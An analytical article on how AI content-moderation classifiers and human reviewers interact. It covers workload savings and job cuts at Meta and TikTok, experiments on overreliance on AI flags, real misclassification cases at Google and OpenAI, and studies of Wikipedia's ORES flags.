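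How much work this saves depends on the rule. Chen and colleagues measured the saving as the largest share of videos the model could label without overall quality falling below that of people working alone. It was 85% for inappropriate promotions, 52% for clickbait and 27% for sexually suggestive content. For sexually suggestive content, people working alone scored 0.73 out of a maximum of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, so the standard to match was well short of perfect.

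These shares count videos. The saving in working time is likely to be smaller, because videos that are easy for the model are probably quick for a person to review too. TikTok's engineers still depend on people for the worked examples and expanded definitions, although they expect to reuse most of these for a long time.

### How far Meta and TikTok have gone

In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon cut back on outside firms, such as Accenture, that supply moderators. By June, large language models had taken over half of all requests for human review, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Meta aims to have AI handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year.

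Other outlets have misreported that target. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) refers to staff in the headline but tasks in the article, and omits the restriction to certain content types. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes a plan to replace 90% of Meta's content moderation. The Decoder, like heise, limits the figure to some types of content.

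If AI handles 90% of review requests for certain types of content, its share of all requests could be much lower. For example, if those types make up 40% of requests and AI continues to handle half of the rest, its overall share would be 66%. Even a 90% fall in human review tasks would not mean a 90% fall in staff, since the remaining cases are likely to take longer and people also have to test the models.

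People are still losing their jobs. Contractors are the first to lose work, as Meta lets its contracts with their employers lapse, but APC notes that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included people on its integrity teams, which deal with abuse of the platform. Employees have since said some teams have half to two-thirds of their former staff. Sources told the Financial Times that Meta wants the savings, potentially billions of dollars a year, to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denies this and says its aim is better moderation.

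TikTok's best-known figure is a share of removals, not of reviews. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automation. If software deletes 97 videos while people review 1,000 flagged ones and delete three, automation accounts for 97% of removals, but people have made 91% of the decisions. So the figure can't be compared with Meta's 50%, and it doesn't measure how much work is left for TikTok's moderators.

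TikTok has also been cutting moderators' jobs. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. By November more than 400 jobs there were at risk, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). A House of Commons committee complained that the company had not shown that users would be as safe after the cuts. In July 2026 TikTok cut more trust and safety jobs in Singapore, and media reported other cuts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The next month it began offering redundancy terms in Dublin. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) put the overall loss there at about 300 jobs, after the creation of 320 new posts.

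TikTok and Meta are moving some moderation work elsewhere while they bet on AI, according to Israel (2026) in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*. *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024), by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reports an email from an earlier round of British cuts in which TikTok told staff it would work more closely with outside partners. Many of those partners operate where wages are much lower. In 2022 some moderators at a contractor in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month, compared with about £2,000 in Britain. Job cuts in London or Dublin are therefore weak evidence that a model can do the work.

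### The job that remains

With good triage, a platform needs far fewer reviewers, but each one sees much more material that breaks its rules. In the example of a million posts a day, a reviewer who read 400 posts in the order they arrived would see about one violation a day, while a reviewer who read 400 flagged posts would see 43.

Automatic removal can instead reduce what reviewers have to see by taking down the most blatant material first. Chen and colleagues say that TikTok's system reduces annotators' exposure to distressing content, but they don't report measuring this, and the clickbait and misleading promotions it targets are far from the worst content on the platform. The effect on reviewers presumably depends on whether the software can close cases of violence and abuse without a person confirming them.

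Moderators' accounts suggest that plenty of harmful material still reaches them. Lynda Ouazar, who worked for TikTok for three years, told Elton that she had dealt with material involving terrorism, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse. TBIJ (2025) interviewed 13 current and former moderators in Turkey, where a contractor called Telus is thought to employ about 1,000 people to review TikTok videos. Almost all said the work had affected them, and several reported depression, stress or trouble sleeping. They earned between 19,000 and 35,000 lira a month, compared with a minimum wage of 22,000. Fifteen workers have gone to court, alleging that Telus fired them for trying to form a union.

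We can't tell from thirteen interviews how common such harm is. We also can't tell whether triage has made it worse, because nobody interviewed the same people before and after. But the complaints are similar elsewhere. At the Colombian contractor, TBIJ found inadequate psychological support, extensive surveillance, deductions from pay, and performance targets that were demanding or impossible to meet. *TikTok sued by U.K. content moderator over a toxic workplace culture* (Trivedi, 2024) reports on a lawsuit in which a British moderator also complained of "impossible targets".

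Handing the easy cases to a classifier can make such targets harder to meet. TikTok's annotators take 35 to 80 seconds per video, so someone working eight hours without a break would get through 360 to 820 videos. If the classifier removes the quick ones and the quota stays the same, moderators have less time for each hard one.

The same goes for accuracy, on which the moderators in Turkey also face strict targets. Suppose a reviewer gets 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones right, and four in five cases are easy. The reviewer scores about 94%. If a classifier then takes over all the easy cases, the score falls to 80%, even though the reviewer is as good as before. An employer that kept a 90% target would then be penalising reviewers for working on the hard cases, which it still needs them to review.

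## Whether reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes

Reviewers are supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes. They can fail by upholding a flag on a harmless post or by clearing a post that breaks the rules. The damage from either failure depends on which posts the classifier sends them.

### How errors pass through review

A harmless post comes down after review only if the classifier flags it and a reviewer then upholds the flag. So

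share of harmless posts removed = false positive rate × uphold rate for wrong flags.

In the same way, the share of rule-breaking posts removed is recall times the uphold rate for right flags.

In the example of a million posts a day, the classifier at its middle threshold correctly flags 2,400 posts and wrongly flags 19,940. Suppose reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. The platform then removes 2,160 rule-breaking posts and 1,994 harmless ones. Compared with removing every flagged post, review reduces the share of harmless posts removed from 2% to 0.2%, but 48% of the removed posts still broke no rule.

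These reviewers reject 81% of the flags they see, so that figure alone gives no reason to suspect them of rubber-stamping. In the table, reviewers always uphold 90% of correct flags, while the share of incorrect flags they uphold varies.

| Uphold rate for wrong flags | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong | Overall uphold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 199 | 8% | 11% |
| 10% | 1,994 | 48% | 19% |
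| 30% | 5,982 | 73% | 36% |
| 50% | 9,970 | 82% | 54% |

For only one in ten removals to be wrongful, reviewers would have to uphold no more than about 1.2% of wrong flags, which is hard for someone who reads hundreds of posts a day.

General scepticism doesn't achieve it, because what matters is how well reviewers tell right flags from wrong ones:

right removals ÷ wrong removals = (right flags ÷ wrong flags) × (uphold rate for right flags ÷ uphold rate for wrong flags).

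If reviewers upheld both correct and mistaken flags half as often, they would uphold 45% of flags on rule-breaking posts and 5% of flags on harmless ones. They would remove half as many harmless posts, but 48% of removals would still be wrong, and 1,920 rule-breaking posts would stay up instead of 840.

Of those 840, reviewers saw 240 and wrongly cleared them. The other 600 are the ones that the classifier missed and no reviewer saw.

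The platform could also raise the threshold. If reviewers upheld flags at the same rates, 18% of removals would be wrong at the high threshold and 80% at the low one. The actual gain is probably smaller, because harmless posts with very high scores tend to look like violations, so reviewers presumably uphold more of those flags.

The 10% in this example is invented. Several experiments give some idea of how real people respond to wrong flags, although none studied working content moderators.

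### What a flag does to a reviewer's judgement

Overreliance means accepting a machine's judgement when it is wrong. The share of wrong flags that reviewers uphold measures how often this happens, but not whether the flag caused the mistake, since a reviewer might have made the same one without it. To isolate the flag's effect, researchers have to show people the same material with and without the flag.

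Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, did this with AI-generated video advertisements. The material differs greatly from social media posts, but the process is similar. AI checkers flag possible defects, such as a product that doesn't match its catalogue photos or a mispronounced brand name, and reviewers accept or reject each finding. Five of the company's own reviewers, the closest to professional reviewers in these experiments, went through 120 advertisements containing 562 scenes.

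For 60 of the advertisements, the researchers compared reviews with and without the flags on screen. With flags, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same advertisements without flags marked it as wrong in an average of 26%. One of the two had also taken part in the first round, two weeks earlier, and went from 57% with flags to 19% without.

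The experiment is strong evidence that flags change what experienced reviewers mark, but it doesn't show whether the flags made their reviews more accurate. Reviewers may have relied on the product checker too much, since they accepted 75% of its findings and only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that other people had labelled without seeing its output. However, the checker flagged 70% of scenes in the advertisements and only 47% in the separate set, so the advertisements probably had more defects. If its error rates were the same in both, about 65% of the scenes in the advertisements were defective and about 84% of the flags were right. Reviewers with flags would then have accepted slightly too few of them, and reviewers without flags would have missed more than half of the defects. Assuming equal error rates favours the checker, because the researchers chose its design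 using the labels from the separate set and left out scenes on which the labellers were split.

The same reviewers rejected a much larger share of the pronunciation checker's flags, 153 of 187. They were probably right to reject most of them, as only 28 of the checker's 90 flags were correct in a separate test. One likely reason is that a reviewer can check a pronunciation by listening to one word, but has to compare a moving clip with several photographs to check a product.

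Flags also affect what reviewers notice in the rest of an item. Agarwaal and colleagues looked at scenes that more than one person had reviewed. Only one reviewer marked the product defect in 90% of cases where the checker had missed it, compared with 12% where the checker had flagged it. A moderator checking a video that the classifier flagged for nudity could similarly overlook a threat in the soundtrack.

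But flags may help reviewers stay alert. Without them, the reviewer who did both rounds marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. With them, the figures for the same advertisements were 61%, 50% and 59%. These results come from one person reviewing 60 short videos. Field data from Wikipedia are more useful for judging how flags affect people who do the work for months or years.

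### Which mistakes get through

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of mistakes people catch. The researchers recruited 2,784 Americans through Prolific, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggested figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and how.

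Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the number came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

The classifier's mistakes in moderation are often of this last kind. A reviewer who sees a flagged tweet full of swearing has to know whether the rule covers swearing or only attacks on protected groups. If reviewers in the million-post example upheld 69% of wrong flags, they would remove almost 14,000 harmless posts a day. This estimate is too pessimistic, since Beck's participants learned the rules from a few tutorial screens, while moderators apply them every day.

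*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among ordinary users reporting illegal content. The researchers recruited 450 people in Germany through Prolific and built an imitation of Facebook's reporting form. Participants saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which provision of German law each illegal post broke. A third of the participants had no AI help. The others had AI help that the researchers had made right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

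When the AI suggested a single provision and gave a reason, participants chose correctly 86.7% of the time if the suggestion was right and 46.0% if it was wrong. Wrong suggestions did the most damage when they were near misses, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech, and the least when they had no legal bearing on the post. The experiment can't show how often people would accept a flag on a harmless post, because both posts with AI help were illegal and the researchers excluded participants who reported harmless ones.

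Both experiments suggest that the mistakes reviewers miss are mostly the plausible ones. A better classifier may therefore not reduce the number of wrongly removed posts. If an improved model makes half as many false positives, but the remaining ones are twice as likely to fool a reviewer, the platform removes just as many harmless posts as before.

### Effort, pay and confidence

People also accept more AI suggestions when disagreeing takes more work. Half of Beck's participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the rest only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply a figure rejected fewer suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and how long they took.

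That push toward agreement could do more harm in a moderation queue. Suppose a form asked reviewers to justify rejecting a flag but let them uphold one with a click. If eight in nine flags were wrong, most of the additional flags reviewers upheld would be on harmless posts.

A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of Beck's participants had no clear effect. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that people solving mazes with the help of a simulated AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers when a correct answer paid more. The bonus in the emissions task may have been too small or too hard to win. Or pay may make people check more carefully without helping them spot a mistake they don't understand.

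Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of Beck's participants had answered questions about AI a week before the task. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, since the study did not assign people to be sceptical, and a platform that hired sceptics might not get the same benefit.

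*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) found that people made too little use of AI in a fact-checking experiment. Americans recruited on Prolific, 1,501 in the first stage and 2,000 in the second, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They were not chosen for fact-checking experience. They could search the web, and in the first stage they always saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, a large language model from 2024.

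Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when it gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. Even so, they overrode the AI too often. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to accept its answer without thinking.

The main reason was that participants overrated their own information, not that they distrusted the AI. In an earlier study that Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, by contrast, professional radiologists judged their own accuracy well but gave the AI too little weight. This difference is a good reason to be careful about applying results from crowdworkers to experienced moderators.

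These findings are consistent with the evidence of overreliance, because someone who can't tell good advice from bad will make both mistakes, accepting some bad advice and rejecting some good advice.

### When explanations help

In the earlier experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues review, a model's explanations mostly failed to reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, as Green warned they could. Having the model explain each flag may therefore not help reviewers spot faulty reasoning.

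According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people weigh the effort and benefit of accepting an AI's answer, checking it or doing the task alone. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people will check only if the benefit justifies the extra effort. In earlier experiments, checking often took too much effort to be worthwhile. For instance, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question took about as much effort as reading the passage.

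In five maze experiments with 731 participants, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer on easy mazes. On harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much longer than checking the explanation, people who had explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to check also worked better.

If this carries over to moderation, explanations should help little with a two-line post, which a reviewer can read as quickly as the explanation. They should help more with an hour-long video, where a timestamp for the alleged violation saves a long search. But the reviewer may go straight to that moment and miss the opening minutes, which might show that the video is a documentary.

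The form of the explanation also affected how often participants in the experiment on illegal content caught the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of those who saw arguments for and against several legal provisions chose correctly, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a single suggestion with a reason. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In those cases, the median decision took 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 seconds with the single suggestion.

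If these figures are right, a single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Its accuracy is far lower than that in a hate speech queue where most flags are wrong.

The arguments for and against did not improve the explanations participants wrote for their reports. When the AI had favoured too broad an offence, 92% of participants who saw the arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single suggestion. That difference could be chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues' results show no sign that the arguments reduce excessive removals.

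### Hiding the score, judging first and planting errors

Platforms could instead hide the classifier's score from reviewers. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared several arrangements:

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% |
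| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been correct in about 73.3% of cases. Hiding its assessment lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points when people decided every case, but by almost nothing when they decided only the uncertain ones. The second arrangement resembles a moderation system with two thresholds, where reviewers see only posts with middling scores. A platform using such a system would seem to lose little by hiding the scores, though it might not gain much either.

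The researchers also estimated accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to the old model's. Working alone with web access, the model was right 86.4% of the time. Sending people the 14% of statements it was least certain about would raise that only to 86.7%, and letting people decide everything with its help would lower it to 83.0%. These statements were politically neutral and had answers that someone could look up, so the result applies better to factual claims than to disputes over what counts as hateful.

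Even when a platform hides the classifier's score, reviewers know that a post is in their queue because the classifier flagged it. Mixing in unflagged posts could prevent this and would also help the platform estimate how many violations the classifier misses. But reviewers in the million-post example would have to read about 1,600 unflagged posts to find one violation.

Green suggests asking people for a judgement before they see the algorithm's, but the evidence for this is limited. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best accuracy possible from combining participants' stated probabilities with the AI's was 75.3%, barely better than letting the AI decide the confident cases. However, participants had already seen the AI's probability when they gave their own, so this is only a weak test of asking first.

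A related approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can use the AI's help, for example by delaying the explanation. In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, it led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so such designs may be hard to keep in a workplace.

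Planting known errors is more promising as a measurement. A platform could take posts that a careful panel has agreed are harmless, put them in the queue as if the classifier had flagged them, and count how many of those flags reviewers uphold. About 400 such posts, less than 2% of one day's queue in the million-post example, would be enough to estimate an uphold rate of 10% to within roughly three percentage points. Errors may be more common in some languages or groups of users than in others, and the platform would need a larger sample to compare them.

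Posts planted to test reviewers would have to resemble the classifier's real mistakes. Beck's participants would have looked like good reviewers if tested on typing errors, and bad ones if tested on errors about the rules. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute for planted errors, since reviewers who agree may all have followed the flag.

Planted errors may not make reviewers more careful. Half of Beck's participants started with three wrong suggestions, and they did no better on later ones than people who started with three right suggestions. But nobody told them the first three were wrong, and feedback might have made a difference.

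A more unusual approach is to have people decide in advance where to trust the classifier. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowdworkers to choose keywords that identified comments where a toxicity classifier seemed reliable. The system then acted only on comments that contained a keyword and that the classifier judged toxic. The combination had higher precision than the classifier alone. It also did better than a plain keyword filter when the classifier was trained on comments from the same community, but worse when the classifier was trained on other data.

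Lai and colleagues also mention trying a version of their model on a Reddit community, where it reported comments to the volunteer moderators. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it produced too many false positives. This is only an anecdote, but volunteers can get rid of a bad classifier, which contractors with a quota presumably can't do.

### Two cases outside the laboratory

In February 2021, Google disabled the account of a father in San Francisco after its software flagged photographs of his naked toddler as child sexual abuse material. He had taken them for a doctor, The New York Times reported in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). Police investigated for nearly ten months and concluded that no crime had occurred, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. The father lost his emails, his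 contacts, his phone plan and pictures of his son's first years.

EFF blames Google's human review as well as its algorithm. Google employees looked through a father's whole collection of family pictures, not just the flagged one, and the company still refused to restore his account after he sent it the police findings. The newspaper found a similar case in Houston, where a paediatrician had asked for the pictures and the father's phone had backed them up automatically. Gizmodo adds that the Houston father lost his email account while he and his wife were buying a house.

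Beck's participants found this kind of mistake the hardest to catch. The photograph may look much like the material the rule forbids, and the picture doesn't show that a doctor asked for it. Reviewers also have a strong reason to uphold such flags, since clearing a real image of abuse would be a far worse mistake than reporting a medical one.

Two cases can't show how common these errors are. Google made more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If one in a thousand of those accounts belonged to an innocent person, Google would have wrongly disabled about 270 accounts that year. Google now allows two appeals in such cases and says that one of its reviewers assesses the second.

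In the other case, the flag was right. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible use in furthering violence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

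The reviewers did not simply overlook the danger. 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what happened after the flag:

1. The automated system passed the conversations to a team that investigates serious misuse.
2. About a dozen employees discussed whether to call the police, and some investigators wanted to, because they thought the messages might point to a real plan.
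3. Managers and lawyers decided against it. They judged the messages to be fantasy and were concerned about the user's privacy.
4. OpenAI closed the account. Two days later, the user logged in to another existing account and went on having similar conversations for months.
5. OpenAI established that the two accounts belonged to the same person only after the shooting.

The reviewers upheld the flag, but OpenAI chose too weak a response. At the time, its standard for contacting the police was a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", according to The Standard. OpenAI has since changed its procedures and says it would report the account today.

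*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits blame OpenAI's global affairs team, which a political strategist leads, for overruling the investigators. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued the company in California over its failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). If the lawsuits are right, better interfaces or more attentive reviewers would not have helped, because some of the people who read the conversations had already reached the right conclusion but lacked the authority to act on it.

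A lower threshold for calling the police might have prevented the shooting, but it would also have sent officers to the homes of people who were only fantasising. An outsider would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI's investigators had seen, and how many of those users never hurt anyone, to judge whether the old threshold was reasonable.

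## What flags did to human judgement on Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes every edit and every decision to undo one, so researchers can see what volunteers do with flags in their ordinary work. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) tested whether a flag makes people more likely to undo an edit, and whether that depends on who made the edit. They studied 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. Halfaker had earlier led development of the classifier behind the flags at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers. The foundation also helped fund the study, but the data and code are public.

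### ORES and the coloured flags

Most edits to Wikipedia go live at once, and volunteers check them afterwards. A reviewer who finds a bad edit can revert it, restoring the page to an earlier version. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) estimate in *ORES* that reading the 290,000 edits made each day across all languages would take 483 hours of work, even at ten edits a minute. A classifier that rules out nine edits in ten cuts this to about 48 hours.

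ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, gives each edit a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the edit damages the article. Volunteers labelled edits to train it, using a form that hid who had made each edit to limit prejudice against newcomers. However, ORES itself does take the editor into account. Halfaker and Geiger used it to score the same edit twice, and the estimated probability of damage was 6.1% with the editor listed as registered and 8.8% with the editor listed as unregistered.

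Most of the AI system's flags are wrong at the settings reviewers need. At a threshold that catches about 75% of damaging edits on English Wikipedia, the system flags 12% of all edits, and only about 22% of those flags are right.

Reviewers see the flags as coloured dots in a list of recent changes. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". Yellow catches the most damage but is wrong most often. Orange and red appear by default, while reviewers have to switch yellow on.

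The list also shows unregistered editors as IP addresses and puts the names of registered editors who have no profile page in red instead of blue. Reviewers treat these as warning signs because unregistered editors and newcomers cause more damage on average. The philosopher Paul de Laat argues that reviewers rely on these signs too much. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call this overprofiling, where reviewers scrutinise people who carry a warning sign and overlook others whose edits are just as bad. It can do lasting harm, because newcomers are less likely to keep editing after someone reverts their work.

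### Comparing edits on either side of a threshold

Flagged edits are worse on average, so reviewers would revert them more often than unflagged ones even if they ignored the flags. To isolate the effect of the flag, TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cutoff. An edit that scores just above an ORES threshold is about as likely to be damaging as one just below it, but only the higher-scoring edit gets the flag. If reviewers revert the flagged edits much more often, the flag is probably the reason.

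The researchers kept edits whose scores were within 0.03 of a threshold and left out edits by bots. They counted a revert if someone other than the edit's author undid it within 48 hours. For each threshold they then estimated

log-odds of a revert = baseline for the language + slope × distance from the threshold + jump if flagged,

and let the slope change at the threshold. The slope accounts for the gradual rise in reverts as scores rise, which leaves the effect of the flag in the jump.

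| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, "maybe damaging" | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Orange, "likely damaging" | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Red, "very likely damaging" | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

In the model's predictions for English Wikipedia, a yellow flag roughly tripled the chance of a revert and an orange flag nearly doubled it. The model let only the baseline odds of a revert differ between languages, so the predictions assume that a flag multiplies those odds by the same amount in every language.

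### Which editors the flags affected

The next table splits the average predictions by type of editor. The rows come from separate models, so they don't add up exactly.

| Flag | Editors | Chance of a revert just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Yellow | Registered, no profile page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow | Registered, with a profile page | 4.0% | 7.4% |
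| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Reviewers treated unregistered and registered editors more equally with flags than without them. The gap between the two groups shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6 at the orange threshold, and from about 9 points to 5 at the yellow threshold. In a blog post on the study, TeBlunthuis explains that reviewers were already watching unregistered editors, so the flags mostly helped them find damage by registered editors that they would have missed. He finds the smaller gap surprising because ORES, the classifier behind the flags, was biased against unregistered editors.

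This is a limited kind of fairness, because the flags also raised unregistered editors' chance of a revert. The gap closed only because registered editors' chance rose more. At the red threshold, though, the flag raised the odds of a revert more for unregistered editors than for registered ones.

The results for profile pages are less encouraging. Without a yellow flag, reviewers treated registered editors much the same whether or not they had a page. With a flag, the gap in revert rates between those with and without a page grew from under 2 points to nearly 11. About half the registered edits near the yellow threshold came from people without a page, so they must have received most of the extra reverts of registered editors. Once flagged, their edits were almost as likely to be reverted as those of unregistered editors, while established editors with a page kept most of their advantage.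 Yellow flags seem to have narrowed the gap between registered and unregistered editors largely by leading reviewers to treat newer account holders more like unregistered editors.

At the orange and red thresholds, the researchers detected no difference between editors with and without a profile page. They could easily have missed one, since editors with a page made only about 1% of the edits near the orange threshold and fewer than 700 edits near the red one.

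TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest several explanations, but we can't tell from the data which is right. Reviewers may never have overprofiled editors without a page, in which case there was no bias for flags to correct. ORES was also somewhat biased against these editors, so their flagged edits may have been less damaging than other people's. Or a flag may replace some warning signs and reinforce others. A reviewer who sees a yellow dot next to a red name has two reasons to be suspicious, and may revert an edit they would have left alone if they had seen only one of them.

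### Did flags sway reviewers or direct them?

A flag can change which edits a reviewer reads or what the reviewer concludes after reading them. Either effect alone could cause the entire increase in reverts.

The researchers knew which edits people reverted but not which ones they had read, so they couldn't separate the flags' effect on reviewers' judgement from their effect on which edits reviewers read. For example, reviewers might revert 19% of the edits they read near the yellow threshold, whether or not there is a flag. If they read 30% of the unflagged edits and 90% of the flagged ones, they would revert 5.7% of the unflagged edits and 17.1% of the flagged ones. This matches the study's result, even though nobody in the example deferred to ORES. If reviewers instead read every edit on both sides of the threshold, the same figures would mean that the flags had changed their minds about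 more than a tenth of the edits.

Reviewers didn't revert every flagged edit. They left in place more than four in five edits just above the yellow threshold and about half of those just above the orange one.

To look for mistakes, the researchers counted reverts that a third person later undid. For edits by unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red. It should have risen if flags were leading reviewers to revert good edits. The researchers found no clear change at the yellow threshold, or at any threshold for registered editors without a profile page.

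The percentages are shares of reverts, and flags produced many more reverts. The decline therefore doesn't show that flags reduce the false positive rate, the share of harmless edits that reviewers revert, although TeBlunthuis and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the orange threshold, reviewers would revert 335, and a third person would undo about 10 of those reverts. Just above it, reviewers would revert 502, and a third person would undo about 14. If undone reverts are a fair measure of error, the flag made the average revert slightly more reliable but made unregistered editors more likely to be wrongly reverted.

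The same numbers do give some support to the idea that flags direct people to real damage. For every 1,000 edits, the flag added 167 reverts, and third parties undid only about four more reverts. So the additional reverts seem to have been at least as sound as the ones reviewers made without a flag.

But the share of reverts that are later undone is a weak measure of mistakes. Many wrongful reverts probably go unnoticed, especially when the reverted editor has no account and doesn't come back to complain. A third person who checks the original edit may also have seen the flag. If flags make people less willing to defend an edit, the share of reverts that are undone could fall while the share that are wrongful rises.

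### A later study with smaller effects

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, applied the same design to four million edits from 2019 and 2020 across 17 language editions. They also checked its main assumption, that edits on either side of a threshold differ only in whether they are flagged. The edits were alike in length, number of external links and longest run of repeated characters.

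Wang and Zhu also found that flags led to more reverts, but the effects were much smaller than in the original study by TeBlunthuis and colleagues. A red flag raised the chance of a revert by about 3 percentage points, compared with more than 7 in the original. Across all editions, a yellow flag raised the odds of a revert by only about 2%, whereas in the original it more than tripled them. TeBlunthuis says that Wang and Zhu replicated much of the original work, which is a fair description of the direction of the effect but not of its size.

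Community size may be part of the answer. Wang and Zhu found a strong effect of yellow flags only in small editions, those with fewer than 100,000 new edits a month. There, yellow flags raised the odds of a revert by a factor of about 3.5, close to the original estimate for all languages. Because reverts are rare in these editions, the probability of a revert rose by only 2.4 percentage points. Yellow flags had no positive effect in medium or large editions. Red flags raised the probability by about 3.6 points in large editions but had no detectable effect in small ones. Wang and Zhu think that large communities concentrate on removing the worst damage quickly, while small ones try to catch everything.

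This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since large editions supply most of the edits in both studies. But the smaller estimate for yellow flags is more plausible for a large edition, because reviewers don't see those flags unless they turn them on. The original study's figures for the yellow threshold on English Wikipedia are probably too high.

Wang and Zhu's results also give a little evidence about how flags work. Yellow and orange flags had their clearest effects on articles that few people had recently edited, and no detectable effect on the busiest ones. We would expect this if flags mainly direct attention, since somebody would probably have read an edit to a busy article anyway. It is harder to explain if flags mainly sway people's judgement, unless the people who look after busy articles are also more sure of themselves.

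The fairness results were mixed. Yellow flags narrowed the gap between unregistered and registered editors overall, but orange and red flags made no detectable difference. The effect of yellow flags also varied by edition size, with the gap narrowing in small editions, widening in medium ones and not changing in large ones. Wang and Zhu suggest that red flags can do little to expose damage by registered editors because about 95% of the edits they mark come from unregistered ones.

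### What the design leaves out

Both studies measure the effect of flags only on edits that score close to a threshold. For edits that score far above one, flags may make no difference because the vandalism is already obvious, or they may matter more. The results at the red threshold are also weaker evidence about human judgement, because bots on some language editions automatically revert edits that reach it.

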